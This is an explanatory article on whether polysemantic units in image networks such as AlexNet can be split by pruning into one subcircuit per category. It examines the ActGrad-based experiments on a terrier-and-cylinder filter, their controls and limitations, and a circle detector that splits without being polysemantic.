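# Can every polysemantic unit in a neural network be split into one subcircuit per category?

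## What it means to split a unit into subcircuits

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "tabby cat", through many small calculations in successive layers. Each calculation is called a unit, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. To learn how a network works, researchers often start with single units, collecting the inputs that produce a unit's highest activations and looking for what those inputs have in common. The inputs may all show the same thing, such as dog snouts. If they instead fall into groups that seem unrelated, researchers call the unit polysemantic, by analogy with a word that has several meanings.

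Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked whether one can split the computation behind a polysemantic unit into pieces that each account for the unit's response to a different group of inputs. An older question behind theirs is whether a polysemantic unit has several functions or a single function that people fail to recognise.

### A unit for cats and cars

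The standard example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed that unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

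Inside the network, such a unit does very little. It takes the activations of the units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. That last step goes by the name ReLU. In symbols, if $a_i$ is the activation of the $i$-th unit in the previous layer, $w_i$ the weight on its connection and $b$ the constant, then the unit's activation is

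$$a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i a_i + b\Big).$$

Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one photograph to the next. The layers that feed a unit are upstream of it. In an image network, early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later layers build on these to detect wheels or floppy ears.

In a convolutional image network, the unit under study is usually a whole channel, or filter, which is a single set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. A channel that responds to a cat's face therefore does so wherever the face appears. A connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, called a kernel, rather than a single number. "Unit" here means either a single neuron or a channel, because the argument is the same for both.

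A concept here is a property of inputs that a person could name, such as "cat face". A category is a group of a unit's strongly activating inputs that share a concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call a unit monosemantic if it corresponds to one concept and polysemantic if it is associated with several unrelated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes these concepts as ones that "appear unrelated from a human perspective", so whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on the person judging it.

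### Circuits, subcircuits and the split

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as any set of features in a network together with the weights between them, usually a small set that a person had picked out by eye. They showed, for instance, a car detector that uses features for windows above and wheels below. Hamblin and colleagues pointed out that the car detector has many other connections, and that nobody had measured how much of its response would remain without them.

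Their own definition builds the measurement in. Take a trained network with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$, a unit whose activation on input $x$ is $f(\theta; x)$, and a set of inputs $D$. A circuit is a copy of the network in which each weight either keeps its value or becomes zero, with no more than some number $\kappa$ of them left. One wants the copy $\bar\theta$ that disturbs the unit least:

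$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{x \in D} \big|\, f(\theta; x) - f(\bar\theta; x)\, \big| \quad \text{with each } \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\} \text{ and at most } \kappa \text{ of them nonzero.}$$

Each weight must either keep its original value or be removed, so the remaining weights cannot be retrained. Engineers who prune a network to reduce the compute it needs normally retrain the remaining weights afterwards. That would defeat the purpose here, because the retrained weights might compute the response in a new way, and the aim is to study the computation the network already contains.

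If $D$ is a broad sample of photographs, the result is a circuit for the unit as a whole. If $D$ holds only cat faces, the result is a subcircuit that only has to reproduce the unit's activations on cat faces. The formula does not constrain how this subcircuit responds to a picture of a car. It may respond as strongly as the full network did, or not at all.

A category-wise split is a set of subcircuits, one for each category. Each subcircuit keeps the unit's response to its own category and loses the response to the others. The complete network already meets the first condition, so only the second is evidence that the unit has been split.

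### Two accounts of the same unit

Why would anything respond to both cats and cars? Hamblin and colleagues set out two possibilities, with a cat-and-car filter as their illustration.

On the shared-property account, pictures of cats and cars have some visual property in common, and the unit detects that property. People miss it because cats and cars differ so much in meaning. On this account, the unit performs only one computation, and people call it polysemantic because they lack a word for what it detects.

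Units that are hard to interpret sometimes turn out to detect a single property. Some units in the early layers of InceptionV1 at first confused Olah and colleagues, but turned out to detect fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which is a useful sign of an object's edge against a blurred background. The property is simple, but hardly anyone would have thought of it beforehand. Another unit in the network seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until *Feature Visualization* produced a more varied set of images for it, which pointed to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of about the right texture and colour, so "dog or spoon" would have been a poor description of the unit.

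Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron in a language model that is active both for text about lenders and for text about riversides. The text falls into two categories by meaning but only one by spelling, since all of it contains the word "bank", and the neuron may simply detect that word. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* extends this to properties the observer has no word for. In the comment's example, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studies a part of a model that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher labels the part polysemantic.

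On the separate-computation account, one part of the network detects cats, another detects cars, and the two happen to send their results to the same unit, so cats and cars need not have any property in common. Olah and colleagues take this view of the cat-and-car unit because of images they made by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise the unit's activation. The images contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that looks like a blend or a shared feature. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, argues that if the unit detected "sleekness", a large and varied set of images that excite it should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, but only cats and cars appear.

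That is decent evidence, but it rests on not having found a common property. It depends on how widely the search for images ranged and on whether a person would recognise the common property in those images. The shared-property account says people are bad at recognising such properties, and they could identify the fur detector because fur has a name.

Separate computations usually meet in one unit because of superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. A layer of $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept has one of these directions instead of its own unit, the layer can hold more concepts than units, and most units then take part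 in several concepts. The drawback is interference, which means that when one concept is present, others that overlap with it look faintly present too. Interference stays small while concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together and a ReLU can cut off the faint false signals.

InceptionV1 seems to contain an example. Olah and colleagues found a unit in the layer mixed4c that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than to a dedicated car detector. The network finishes the car computation before combining it with the dog computation.

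Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that they can occur in a layer with more than enough dimensions for all its concepts, if the concepts' directions are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the units. Bereska and Gavves add that noise during training may encourage a network to spread one concept redundantly over several units. In any of these cases, the signals for cats and for cars could still reach the unit through different connections. A successful split would therefore be evidence that the computations are separate, but little evidence of why they share a unit.

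### What happens when one cuts the connections

The accounts differ once somebody tries to keep a unit's response to cats and remove its response to cars. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\ 3w + 3h - 1)$, where $w$ is the activation of a whisker detector in the previous layer and $h$ is that of a headlight detector. A cat photograph with $w = 1$ and $h = 0$ gives an activation of 2, and so does a car photograph with the values reversed. Setting the weight on $h$ to zero leaves the cat's activation at 2 and reduces the car's to 0. Setting only the weight on $w$ to zero does the reverse, so the unit splits completely into a cat subcircuit and a car subcircuit.

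A different unit could instead detect a single property $s$, present in both photographs, and compute $\max(0,\ 3s - 1)$. Both photographs again give 2. This unit has only one connection, so a subcircuit keeps both responses or neither. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that, in general, if the categories share one computation, nobody should be able to isolate the response to either. The test is appealing because nobody has to guess what the shared property is.

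Real units may well combine shared and category-specific inputs. Suppose the unit computes $\max(0,\ 2s + w + h - 1)$, where $s$ is a property common to cats and cars, $w$ is whiskers and $h$ is headlights. Both photographs still give 2. Cutting the headlight connection leaves the cat's response at 2 and lowers the car's to 1. Cutting the connection to $s$ as well removes the cat's response too. So only half of the car's response can be removed without affecting the cat's, and whether that counts as a split depends on how complete the separation has to be.

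The invented units are also only one layer deep. Real whisker and headlight detectors both depend on earlier edge detectors, probably many of the same ones. So even on the separate-computation account, two subcircuits should share connections near the pixels and diverge later. Neither account settles how early they diverge.

### Three questions

The separate-computation account suggests that every polysemantic unit can be split by category, and much later work assumes this. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts of polysemantic neurons, explicitly assumes that when distinct concepts activate the same unit, the model must have used different upstream circuits. A unit that detects the word "bank" would be an exception if "lender" and "riverside" count as distinct concepts.

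After examining polysemantic filters, Hamblin and colleagues asked, "might subcircuit decomposition apply to features that don't have clear polysemanticity?" It might, because a unit for a single concept still builds its response from parts, and different examples of the concept may use different parts. If such units also split, then splitting cannot be used as a test for polysemanticity.

A successful split does not necessarily show that the network has separate mechanisms. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the word "mechanism" to causal models, where it means a function that turns causes into effects. Saying that a unit has a cat mechanism and a car mechanism is therefore a claim about how the intact network produces the unit's activations. Cutting connections is a real intervention, but the resulting measurement is of a network with most of its connections removed. There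 are also $\binom{m}{\kappa}$ ways to keep $\kappa$ connections out of $m$, far too many to try, and a search that rewards a good fit on a few images may find a subset that fits them without being a distinct part of the working network. A failed search doesn't rule out a split either, because the search may have missed it.

There is a difficulty even with a perfect search. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network that has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural way to do this with ReLU units uses the identity

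$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

so some of the units respond to the sum $x + y$. To somebody who varies one number at a time, such a unit looks polysemantic: it is active when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large. Cut its connection to $y$ and the response to $x$ remains, so it splits perfectly well. Yet its job in the network is to register the sum, and one could fairly say that it has a single mechanism with two inputs.

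These questions matter most to people who hope to explain a network unit by unit. Bereska and Gavves observe that if every unit stood for one concept, a full explanation would be no harder than describing all the units and their connections. But Olah and colleagues calculate that when a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections between concepts, which nobody can consider individually. They hoped to "unfold" the network by replacing each polysemantic unit with several pure ones. A reliable split by category would be one way to do this, because each subcircuit would carry one meaning and its own share of the connections.

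If a unit does not split, unfolding it would be a mistake. The label "cats or cars" would fit the collected photographs but fail on other objects with the unnamed property that the unit responds to. If units with a single meaning split just as readily as polysemantic ones, an automatic procedure could keep dividing them into pieces that correspond to no difference anyone cares about, which would lengthen the explanation without improving it.

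## A filter that responds to terriers and to metal cylinders

Hamblin and colleagues tried the split on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They looked most closely at conv5:9, which is filter 9 in the fifth convolutional layer. It activates most strongly on image patches of terrier faces and of metal cylinders with horizontal lines across them. If the shared-property account is correct, nobody can separate these two responses.

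### Scoring the connections

There are too many subsets of connections to try them all, so Hamblin and colleagues scored each connection (a kernel) by estimating how much the filter's activation would change without it. They kept the kernels with the highest scores and left their weights unchanged. Engineers who prune networks to save compute usually delete whole filters, but the lines in a circuit diagram represent kernels, so removing kernels gives a diagram that a person may be able to read.

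Suppose a kernel's output at some position in the image is $a$. Removing the kernel turns that output into zero. The gradient $\partial f/\partial a$ is the rate at which the filter's activation $f$ changes with $a$, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives an estimate of the activation after the removal:

$$f(a = 0) \approx f(a) - a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

The estimated change is therefore the kernel's output multiplied by the gradient. The score takes its name, ActGrad, from this product of activation and gradient. A kernel has an output at every position, so for an image $x$ the score of kernel $j$ is an average over all $H \times W$ of them:

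$$S_j(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left|\, a_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}} \,\right|.$$

A kernel's score for a set of images is the sum of its scores on the individual images. Its score on an image is low if its output there is close to zero or if the filter is insensitive to that output. The total therefore depends on which images are chosen. For example, a kernel that passes on a signal about fur can score highly on terriers and close to zero on cylinders.

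Computing the gradient requires a single number $f$, but a filter produces a map of activations, one per position. To find a circuit for a filter in general, Hamblin and colleagues summed the absolute activations across the map. For subcircuits they used only the highest activation in each image, because the subcircuit has to preserve that response.

Before splitting anything, they checked that the scores could find circuits for whole filters. They took 60 filters from each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, pruned at 13 levels, and measured how well the filters' activations on 2,000 photographs correlated with the original activations. Two other gradient-based scores did about as well as ActGrad, and all three did better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. ActGrad estimates the effect of removing one kernel from an intact network, but the procedure removes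 most of them at once. FORCE, one of the alternatives, addresses this problem by recalculating the scores several times during pruning.

Some filters needed very few of their kernels. For conv3:56, a filter in the third layer, 13 of the 12,864 kernels that feed it were enough to produce activations closely correlated with the original ones. The filter seems to check for a magenta dot at the middle right of its patch, although the image that activates it most makes it look far more complicated. Other filters degraded quickly as kernels were removed. In a version of AlexNet with extra training for sparsity, all 896 filters in the last three layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with half their kernels removed, but their correlations varied widely once a fifth or less of the kernels remained.

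### A worked example with three connections

A unit with three incoming connections illustrates what the method should find for terriers and for cylinders. The weights are 2, 3 and 1, with no added constant. A terrier photograph gives inputs of 2, 0 and 1, and a cylinder photograph gives 0, 1.5 and 1. In a unit this simple, the gradient with respect to each connection's output is 1, so the ActGrad score is the size of the weight times the input, and the estimate is exact.

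| Connection | Weight | Input from terrier | Input from cylinder | Score on terrier | Score on cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The complete unit has an activation of 5 for the terrier and 5.5 for the cylinder. If each subcircuit is limited to two connections, the terrier scores select connections 1 and 3. With only those connections, the activation stays at 5 for the terrier but drops to 1 for the cylinder. The cylinder scores select connections 2 and 3, which give an activation of 5.5 for the cylinder and 1 for the terrier.

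The cylinder's activation fell because it depended on a connection that contributes nothing to the filter's response to terriers. The selection did not target the cylinder's activation, since the terrier scores contain no information about cylinders.

The overlap between two subcircuits, also called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Here the subcircuits share only connection 3, out of three connections in total, so their overlap is 1/3.

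Suppose both photographs excite only connection 2, with inputs of 1.5 from the terrier and 2 from the cylinder. The activations are 4.5 and 6. Connection 2 is the only one with a score above zero for either photograph, so both searches select it. Each subcircuit reproduces both activations, and the overlap is 1.

### How the filter came to be chosen

Hamblin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to find candidates. For each filter, they collected its 300 highest activations on the ImageNet training photographs, taking at most one from each photograph, and cropped each photograph to the patch that influences the activation. They then recorded how every filter in the same layer responded to each patch. In the fifth layer, this gives a list of 256 numbers per patch.

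They reasoned that a polysemantic filter responds strongly to all 300 patches, while the layer as a whole responds differently to different kinds of patch, so the lists should fall into separate clusters. To find these clusters they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying densely together and leaves the others unassigned. The user sets the minimum cluster size, in this case 10 patches, but not the number of clusters. HDBSCAN could have returned anywhere from 0 to 30 clusters, but it rarely returned more than two. Many of the filters it picked out also looked polysemantic to a person, including conv5:9.

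### Keeping one response and losing the other

For conv5:9, they calculated one set of ActGrad scores from the terrier patches and another from the cylinder patches. With each set they built 70 subcircuits, decreasing the share of kernels kept from 50% to 0.5% of those that feed the filter, in equal steps.

Correlation was no longer a suitable measure of success. All the terrier patches produce similarly high activations, so a correlation among them would mostly reflect small differences that do not matter here. They used the average absolute change in activation instead, divided by the average original activation:

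$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean of } |f(\theta; x) - f(\bar\theta; x)|}{\text{mean of } f(\theta; x)}.$$

The error is 0 when the subcircuit reproduces the activations exactly and 1 when the response disappears. In the three-connection example, the terrier subcircuit has an error of 0 on the terrier and 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, on the cylinder.

Each subcircuit preserved the activations on its target category until very few kernels were left. Its error on the other category, which played no part in the scoring, rose earlier in the pruning, while there were still plenty of kernels left to reproduce the target category. This happened both for the terrier subcircuit tested on cylinders and for the cylinder subcircuit tested on terriers. If terriers and cylinders excited conv5:9 through one common computation, both errors should have stayed low and then risen together. Hamblin and colleagues also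 generated images that excite each subcircuit, and the images for the two subcircuits looked clearly different.

The evidence comes from this middle range, where one error is low and the other is high. The comparison is less useful at the sparsest end because a circuit may have no unbroken path left from the image to the filter, in which case it doesn't respond to any category. In their tests of whole-filter circuits on the same network, about 6% of circuits had lost every such path when 1% of the kernels were left, and about 30% had when 0.5% were left.

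A split requires a loss of response, but $\Delta$ can't distinguish a loss from an increase. Because it uses absolute differences, it would be equally high if the response to cylinders had doubled or vanished. Pruning can in principle raise an activation, since some kernels inhibit the filter. A real loss of response is more likely, because the two subcircuits produced different images, but plotting the activations would easily have settled the question.

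### Where the two subcircuits diverge

Hamblin and colleagues compared the subcircuits at the last level of pruning where the error on the target category was still below 0.15, calculating the overlap separately for each layer. In the first layer, the two subcircuits use mostly the same kernels, which belong to general-purpose detectors such as edge detectors. The subcircuits diverge in the later layers. The separate-computation account predicts this pattern.

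The overlap depends on the 0.15 error threshold. In the three-connection example, one connection per subcircuit would give errors of 1/5 for the terrier and 1/5.5 for the cylinder. Both are too high, so each subcircuit needs two connections and the overlap is 1/3. With a threshold of 0.25, one connection each would be enough and the overlap would be 0. An overlap of, say, 0.2 therefore means little without knowing the threshold used.

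The number of kernels kept in each layer matters too. Suppose two circuits each keep a fraction $p$ of a layer's kernels, chosen at random and independently. They have about $p^2$ of the kernels in common and $2p - p^2$ in total, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

This is 0.82 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.03 when $p = 0.05$. Two unrelated circuits will therefore appear to share most of a layer if each keeps nearly all of it.

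That is close to the situation in the first layer. When Hamblin and colleagues pruned circuits for 20 random filters to 10% of their kernels, the circuits kept almost the whole first layer. When they rescaled the scores so that every layer had the same range, the circuits kept only 35–60% of it. Neither version was consistently better at preserving the filters' activations. So the conv5:9 subcircuits may share a first layer partly because of how ActGrad scores compare across layers. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) applied a revised method to AlexNet's output units and still kept about 93% of the first layer's weights, which suggests that the early features are useful for nearly everything.

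The divergence in later layers could be an artefact of the same kind, since two small random selections hardly overlap. But the selections here are not random, and a direct test could show how much overlap the procedure gives when the images have no categories to separate.

### The random-split control

Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder patches, divided them randomly into two halves, and extracted a subcircuit for each half. Each half contains both terriers and cylinders, so if the method works as intended, the two subcircuits should be the same.

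If each half in the three-connection example contains one terrier and one cylinder, adding the scores from the table gives 4, 4.5 and 2 for both halves. Both halves therefore lead to the same selection, however many connections one keeps.

For conv5:9, each subcircuit preserved the activations on the other half of the patches as well as on its own, and the two subcircuits overlapped heavily in every layer. This rules out the possibility that the later layers diverge merely because each subcircuit keeps few kernels there. It also argues against overfitting, because a procedure that picked kernels to suit particular photographs would have produced different subcircuits from two random sets of photographs.

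The control does not show what makes the terriers and cylinders separable. Any two groups of images that differ consistently in appearance might use different kernels, even if they are examples of the same concept. Testing this would require dividing a monosemantic unit's inputs into two groups that look different and trying to separate them. Hamblin and colleagues did something similar with a filter that detects circles.

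Their second polysemantic filter, conv5:161, responds to monkey faces and to written text. They repeated the whole analysis on it and report that it also splits. This example is useful because monkey faces and written text look even less alike than terriers and ribbed metal.

### How much two filters can establish

There is strong evidence that conv5:9 does not rely on a single shared computation for terriers and metal cylinders. Its terrier subcircuit reproduces nearly all of the terrier response but departs much sooner from the cylinder response, which is hard to explain if the filter detects only one property. Part of the response may still be common to both categories, because the test shows only that the two errors separate, which can happen without the cylinder response falling to zero.

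The experiment does not give enough support for the wider conclusion. Hamblin and colleagues say that the splitting works for "many such features", but they show only two. They do not say how many filters passed the clustering step, how many of those they tried to split, or whether any failed. Even if conv5:9 and conv5:161 were a random sample, two successes would not show that splitting usually works. If only 22% of polysemantic filters could be split, there would still be about a 5% chance that two filters picked at random could both be split.

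The sample was also not random, because the clustering step excludes filters whose top images produce similar activations in the rest of the layer, including some filters that ought to resist a split. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used much the same method to cluster the top 100 images of neurons in Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. Images for neuron 35, which responds to apples and to sports scenes, formed a separate cluster for each. Neuron 16 responds to elliptical shapes in many categories of object, and its images formed a single cluster. Someone without the concept of an ellipse might well call neuron 16 polysemantic, but it detects one shared property, and a search for clusters would miss it.

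However, passing the clustering step does not guarantee that a filter will split. *PURE* (2024) points out that a layer's activations depend on all the features in the input, including those unrelated to the unit under study. Terriers and metal cylinders differ in colour, texture and shape, so the other 255 filters in the layer would respond differently to them even if conv5:9 responded only to some stripe-like pattern common to both. In that case, conv5:9 would have passed the clustering step but failed to split, so its successful split does not simply follow from how it was found.

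The number of clusters also depends on the settings. O'Mahony and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to underwater scenes. Its images form one cluster at one setting and two at another, which separates scuba divers from scenes such as coral. HDBSCAN's clusters depend on its settings too. With a minimum of 10 patches per cluster, a filter can qualify even if its two clusters cover a small part of the 300 patches.

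Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a way to check whether a unit's clusters are clearer than chance would produce. They compare how well the clusters match the image labels before and after random shuffling. Their check on how tightly the clusters hold together is less convincing, because it compares the data with rotated copies, and rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged. Hamblin and colleagues used no such test to choose their filters.

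### A network with extra training for sparsity

The two filters also come from an unusual version of AlexNet. Hamblin and colleagues trained the standard pretrained network for another 50 passes through the data, with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. They reasoned that sparse circuits would be easier to find in a network that was already sparse. The resulting network classified 53.03% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.55% for the original. All the kernels in its first layer remained, along with 82% of those in the second and between 54% and 63% in each of the other three.

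Training with a penalty on each kernel may make a unit easier to split. The penalty favors removing weak connections that contribute a little to everything, which would otherwise make the terrier and cylinder subcircuits harder to separate. It could also make the unit harder to split, by favoring the reuse of one kernel for both categories.

Language models provide some evidence for the first effect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. (The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but argues that such circuits may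 not reflect what the model computes.) The sparsest of these models kept about one weight in a thousand, a far smaller fraction than the sparse AlexNet kept, so the effect should be much weaker in AlexNet.

Hamblin and colleagues found sparse circuits for whole filters in ordinary networks, including the original AlexNet, but both of their splits by category are in the sparse version. Running the terrier and cylinder test on the corresponding filter in the original network would have been a simple way to see how much the extra training contributed, if that filter responded to the same two categories before the training.

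### Subnetworks and Superposition

The most direct follow-up is *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a course project at Brown University by Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan. They set out to separate the categories of polysemantic filters in a sparse AlexNet with a different way of choosing connections. They found their filters much as Hamblin and colleagues had, by applying HDBSCAN to the layer's responses to each filter's top images. Their main example is unit 255 in layer 10. Their numbering also counts the steps between AlexNet's five convolutional layers, so layer 10 is the layer that contains conv5:9. Unit 255 responds to dogs and stripes, which is close to conv5:9's terriers and lined metal.

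Instead of scoring each connection once, they learned which ones to keep. Their method, continuous sparsification, freezes the network's weights and multiplies each of them by a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma_t(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-tm}}.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $m$ while $t$ rises from 1 to 200. As $t$ grows, each mask value approaches 0 or 1, so by the end training has in effect either kept or dropped each weight. The training objective has two parts. One penalises the sum of the mask values, which favours small subnetworks. The other rewards the subnetwork for a high activation on images in the dog cluster and a low activation on images outside it.

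The activations for the top 1,000 dog and stripe images overlap in the complete network but form two separate distributions in the dog subnetwork. Anand and colleagues saw the same trend in two more filters in that layer and one in the layer before it. The subnetworks consistently contained 3–7% of the network, whereas the score-based methods stopped working when set to keep less than 10%.

The training objective makes this weaker confirmation than it first appears. Anand and colleagues trained their masks to suppress everything outside the dog cluster, so the low response to stripes is partly a product of the training. Hamblin and colleagues, by contrast, selected connections for terriers without using the cylinders, so their method did not train in the change in the response to cylinders. A sufficiently flexible search might suppress the response to stripes even in a unit that detects one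 shared property, by finding weights that happen to distinguish the two kinds of image. The training also did not require the masked network to reproduce the original activations, only to score dogs high and other images low. This is an easier task than the one Hamblin and colleagues set, and it may account for some of the reduction in size. Anand and colleagues report that the learned masks sometimes changed the filter's behaviour considerably on images outside the training set.

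A more useful result comes from their comparison, in which they also extracted dog subnetworks for unit 255 with ActGrad, SNIP (a third gradient-based score, which Hamblin and colleagues had tested) and FORCE. The two distributions still moved apart, even though none of these scores rewards a low response to stripes. FORCE separated them about as well as the learned masks did. They plotted the activations directly, so the separation between the two groups is visible, which it would not be in a plot of absolute errors. Unit 255 is therefore a third filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that splits by category under the original kind of test.

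However, Anand and colleagues judged the separation by looking at the distributions and did not include a random-split control. The images they generated from the subnetworks are also hard to interpret. Those from the stripe subnetwork appear to contain more alternating bands, but many have large white spots and other artefacts that belong to neither category. Anand and colleagues suggest that the clusters may have been too small or the networks too sparse. Their conclusion that the categories arise through "statistically independent processes" goes further than the experiment, because separate connections can carry strongly correlated signals and they did not measure whether the dog and stripe signals vary independently.

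There appears to be no published replication of the conv5:9 result. The follow-up used the same architecture, again with extra sparsity, and chose its filters by the same kind of clustering, so its choice of network and filters has the same limitations as the original's.

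## A circle detector and a dog-head detector that split without being polysemantic

Splitting can serve as a test for polysemantic units only if units with a single meaning fail to split. In *Pruning for Interpretable, Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, an early version of their paper, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tried to split conv4:53, a filter in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer that seems to have just one meaning. The image patches that activate it most strongly show concentric circles.

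They suspected that the filter responds to circles of many sizes because it contains one circuit for large circles and another for small ones. They drew one large circle and one small one, pruned a subcircuit for each drawing, and tested it on the other drawing. The errors separated, much as they had for terriers and cylinders, and they concluded that the filter can be split. In the later version of the paper, they varied rotation as well as size, and the result for size was different.

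### Quarter-circle arcs

The later experiment used drawings of quarter-circle arcs that differed in radius and rotation. Measuring the filter's activation for every combination gives a response surface, with radius along one axis and rotation along the other. Hamblin and colleagues then pruned a subcircuit to preserve the response to one arc, and measured the whole surface again using only that subcircuit.

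The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A second subcircuit, pruned for an arc at a different rotation, had an overlap (IoU) with the first of less than 0.1. So this circle detector splits into subcircuits that share few kernels.

The likely reason is that the filter adds up signals from curve detectors in earlier layers, each tuned to one orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes this arrangement in InceptionV1, where the curve detectors are ten rotated copies and circle detectors in the next layer combine curves from all around the circle. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the same series, reports that InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii. AlexNet has curve detectors too, and if they also respond to a wide range, the arc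 subcircuit could respond to other sizes because its inputs do.

A small invented unit shows how this produces a split. Let $c_1$ to $c_4$ be detectors for the four quarters of a circle, each with an activation of 1 when its arc is present and 0 otherwise, and let the circle unit compute

$$\max(0,\ 3c_1 + 3c_2 + 3c_3 + 3c_4 - 1).$$

Any single arc gives an activation of 2, and a full circle gives 11. If only the connection from $c_1$ remains, the first arc still gives 2 and the others give 0. The invented cat-and-car unit split in the same way, so cutting connections gives the same result whether the inputs are two quarters of a circle or parts of two unrelated objects.

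However, this split depends on the constant. With $-7$ in place of $-1$, a full circle gives 5 but a single arc gives 0, so a subcircuit would have no arc response to preserve. One can split conv4:53 by arcs only because it responds to incomplete circles.

The two results on size are hard to reconcile. If arcs of different sizes use the same kernels, you would expect large and small circles to do so too. Perhaps a complete small circle excites something that a lone arc doesn't. InceptionV1 has circle detectors at many scales, with the small ones in early layers. If AlexNet has them too, conv4:53 could respond to a small circle through an earlier small-circle detector and to a large one through separate curve detectors. A lone arc of any size would excite only the curve detectors. Nobody seems to have checked this, and the two experiments may also have covered different ranges of size.

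### Corners

Hamblin and colleagues also drew right-angle corners, which inhibit conv4:53. They measured the activation before the ReLU, so an inhibiting image can push it below zero. The pruning also works for inhibition, because the ActGrad score is an absolute value and gives equal weight to kernels that lower the activation and kernels that raise it. It makes sense for corners to inhibit a circle detector, since they help distinguish a circle from a square.

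The inhibition returns when the corner turns far enough, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The main text describes separate circuits for the corners and gives 45°, while the appendix describes a single circuit whose inhibition repeats every 90°. The paper attributes the repetition to line detectors. A corner consists of two lines at right angles, so a quarter turn produces lines with the same orientations in shifted positions.

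The geometry supports 90° as the angle at which one circuit's response repeats. When a corner made of one horizontal and one vertical line turns by 90°, the lines swap orientations, so the corner still has one of each. After a 45° turn it has two diagonals, which excite different line detectors. The lines also change position, but this matters less because a kernel covers several neighbouring positions. A subcircuit that keeps the kernels for horizontal and vertical lines can therefore still respond. The 45° in the main text is correct if it means that corners 45° apart need separate circuits, but one circuit's response can't repeat at that angle.

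The same quarter turn affects an arc differently. An arc's direction changes continuously along its length, and the upper-left quarter of a circle bends the other way from the upper-right quarter. A curve detector tuned to the first arc would not respond to the second. So this turn splits the filter's response to arcs but not its response to corners.

### One drawing for each subcircuit

Each of these subcircuits came from a single drawing, so the scores may partly reflect accidents of that drawing, such as the exact position of an edge or the thickness of a line. The terrier and cylinder subcircuits came from groups of photographs, where features peculiar to one picture tend to average out. Hamblin and colleagues also report no random-split control for conv4:53.

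The experiment partly guards against this. The subcircuit responded to arcs of sizes not used in the pruning, which would be surprising if it had captured only the details of one drawing. The corner subcircuit also still worked after a quarter turn, so pruning on one image does not always produce a subcircuit that fails on every rotated version of that image.

The overlap is harder to interpret because it again depends on how many kernels the subcircuits keep. Two unrelated circuits that each kept 18% of the kernels would have an overlap of about 0.1. If the arc subcircuits keep 30%, an overlap below 0.1 means that they share fewer kernels than unrelated circuits of that size would. If they keep 5%, an overlap of 0.08, for example, would mean that they share more.

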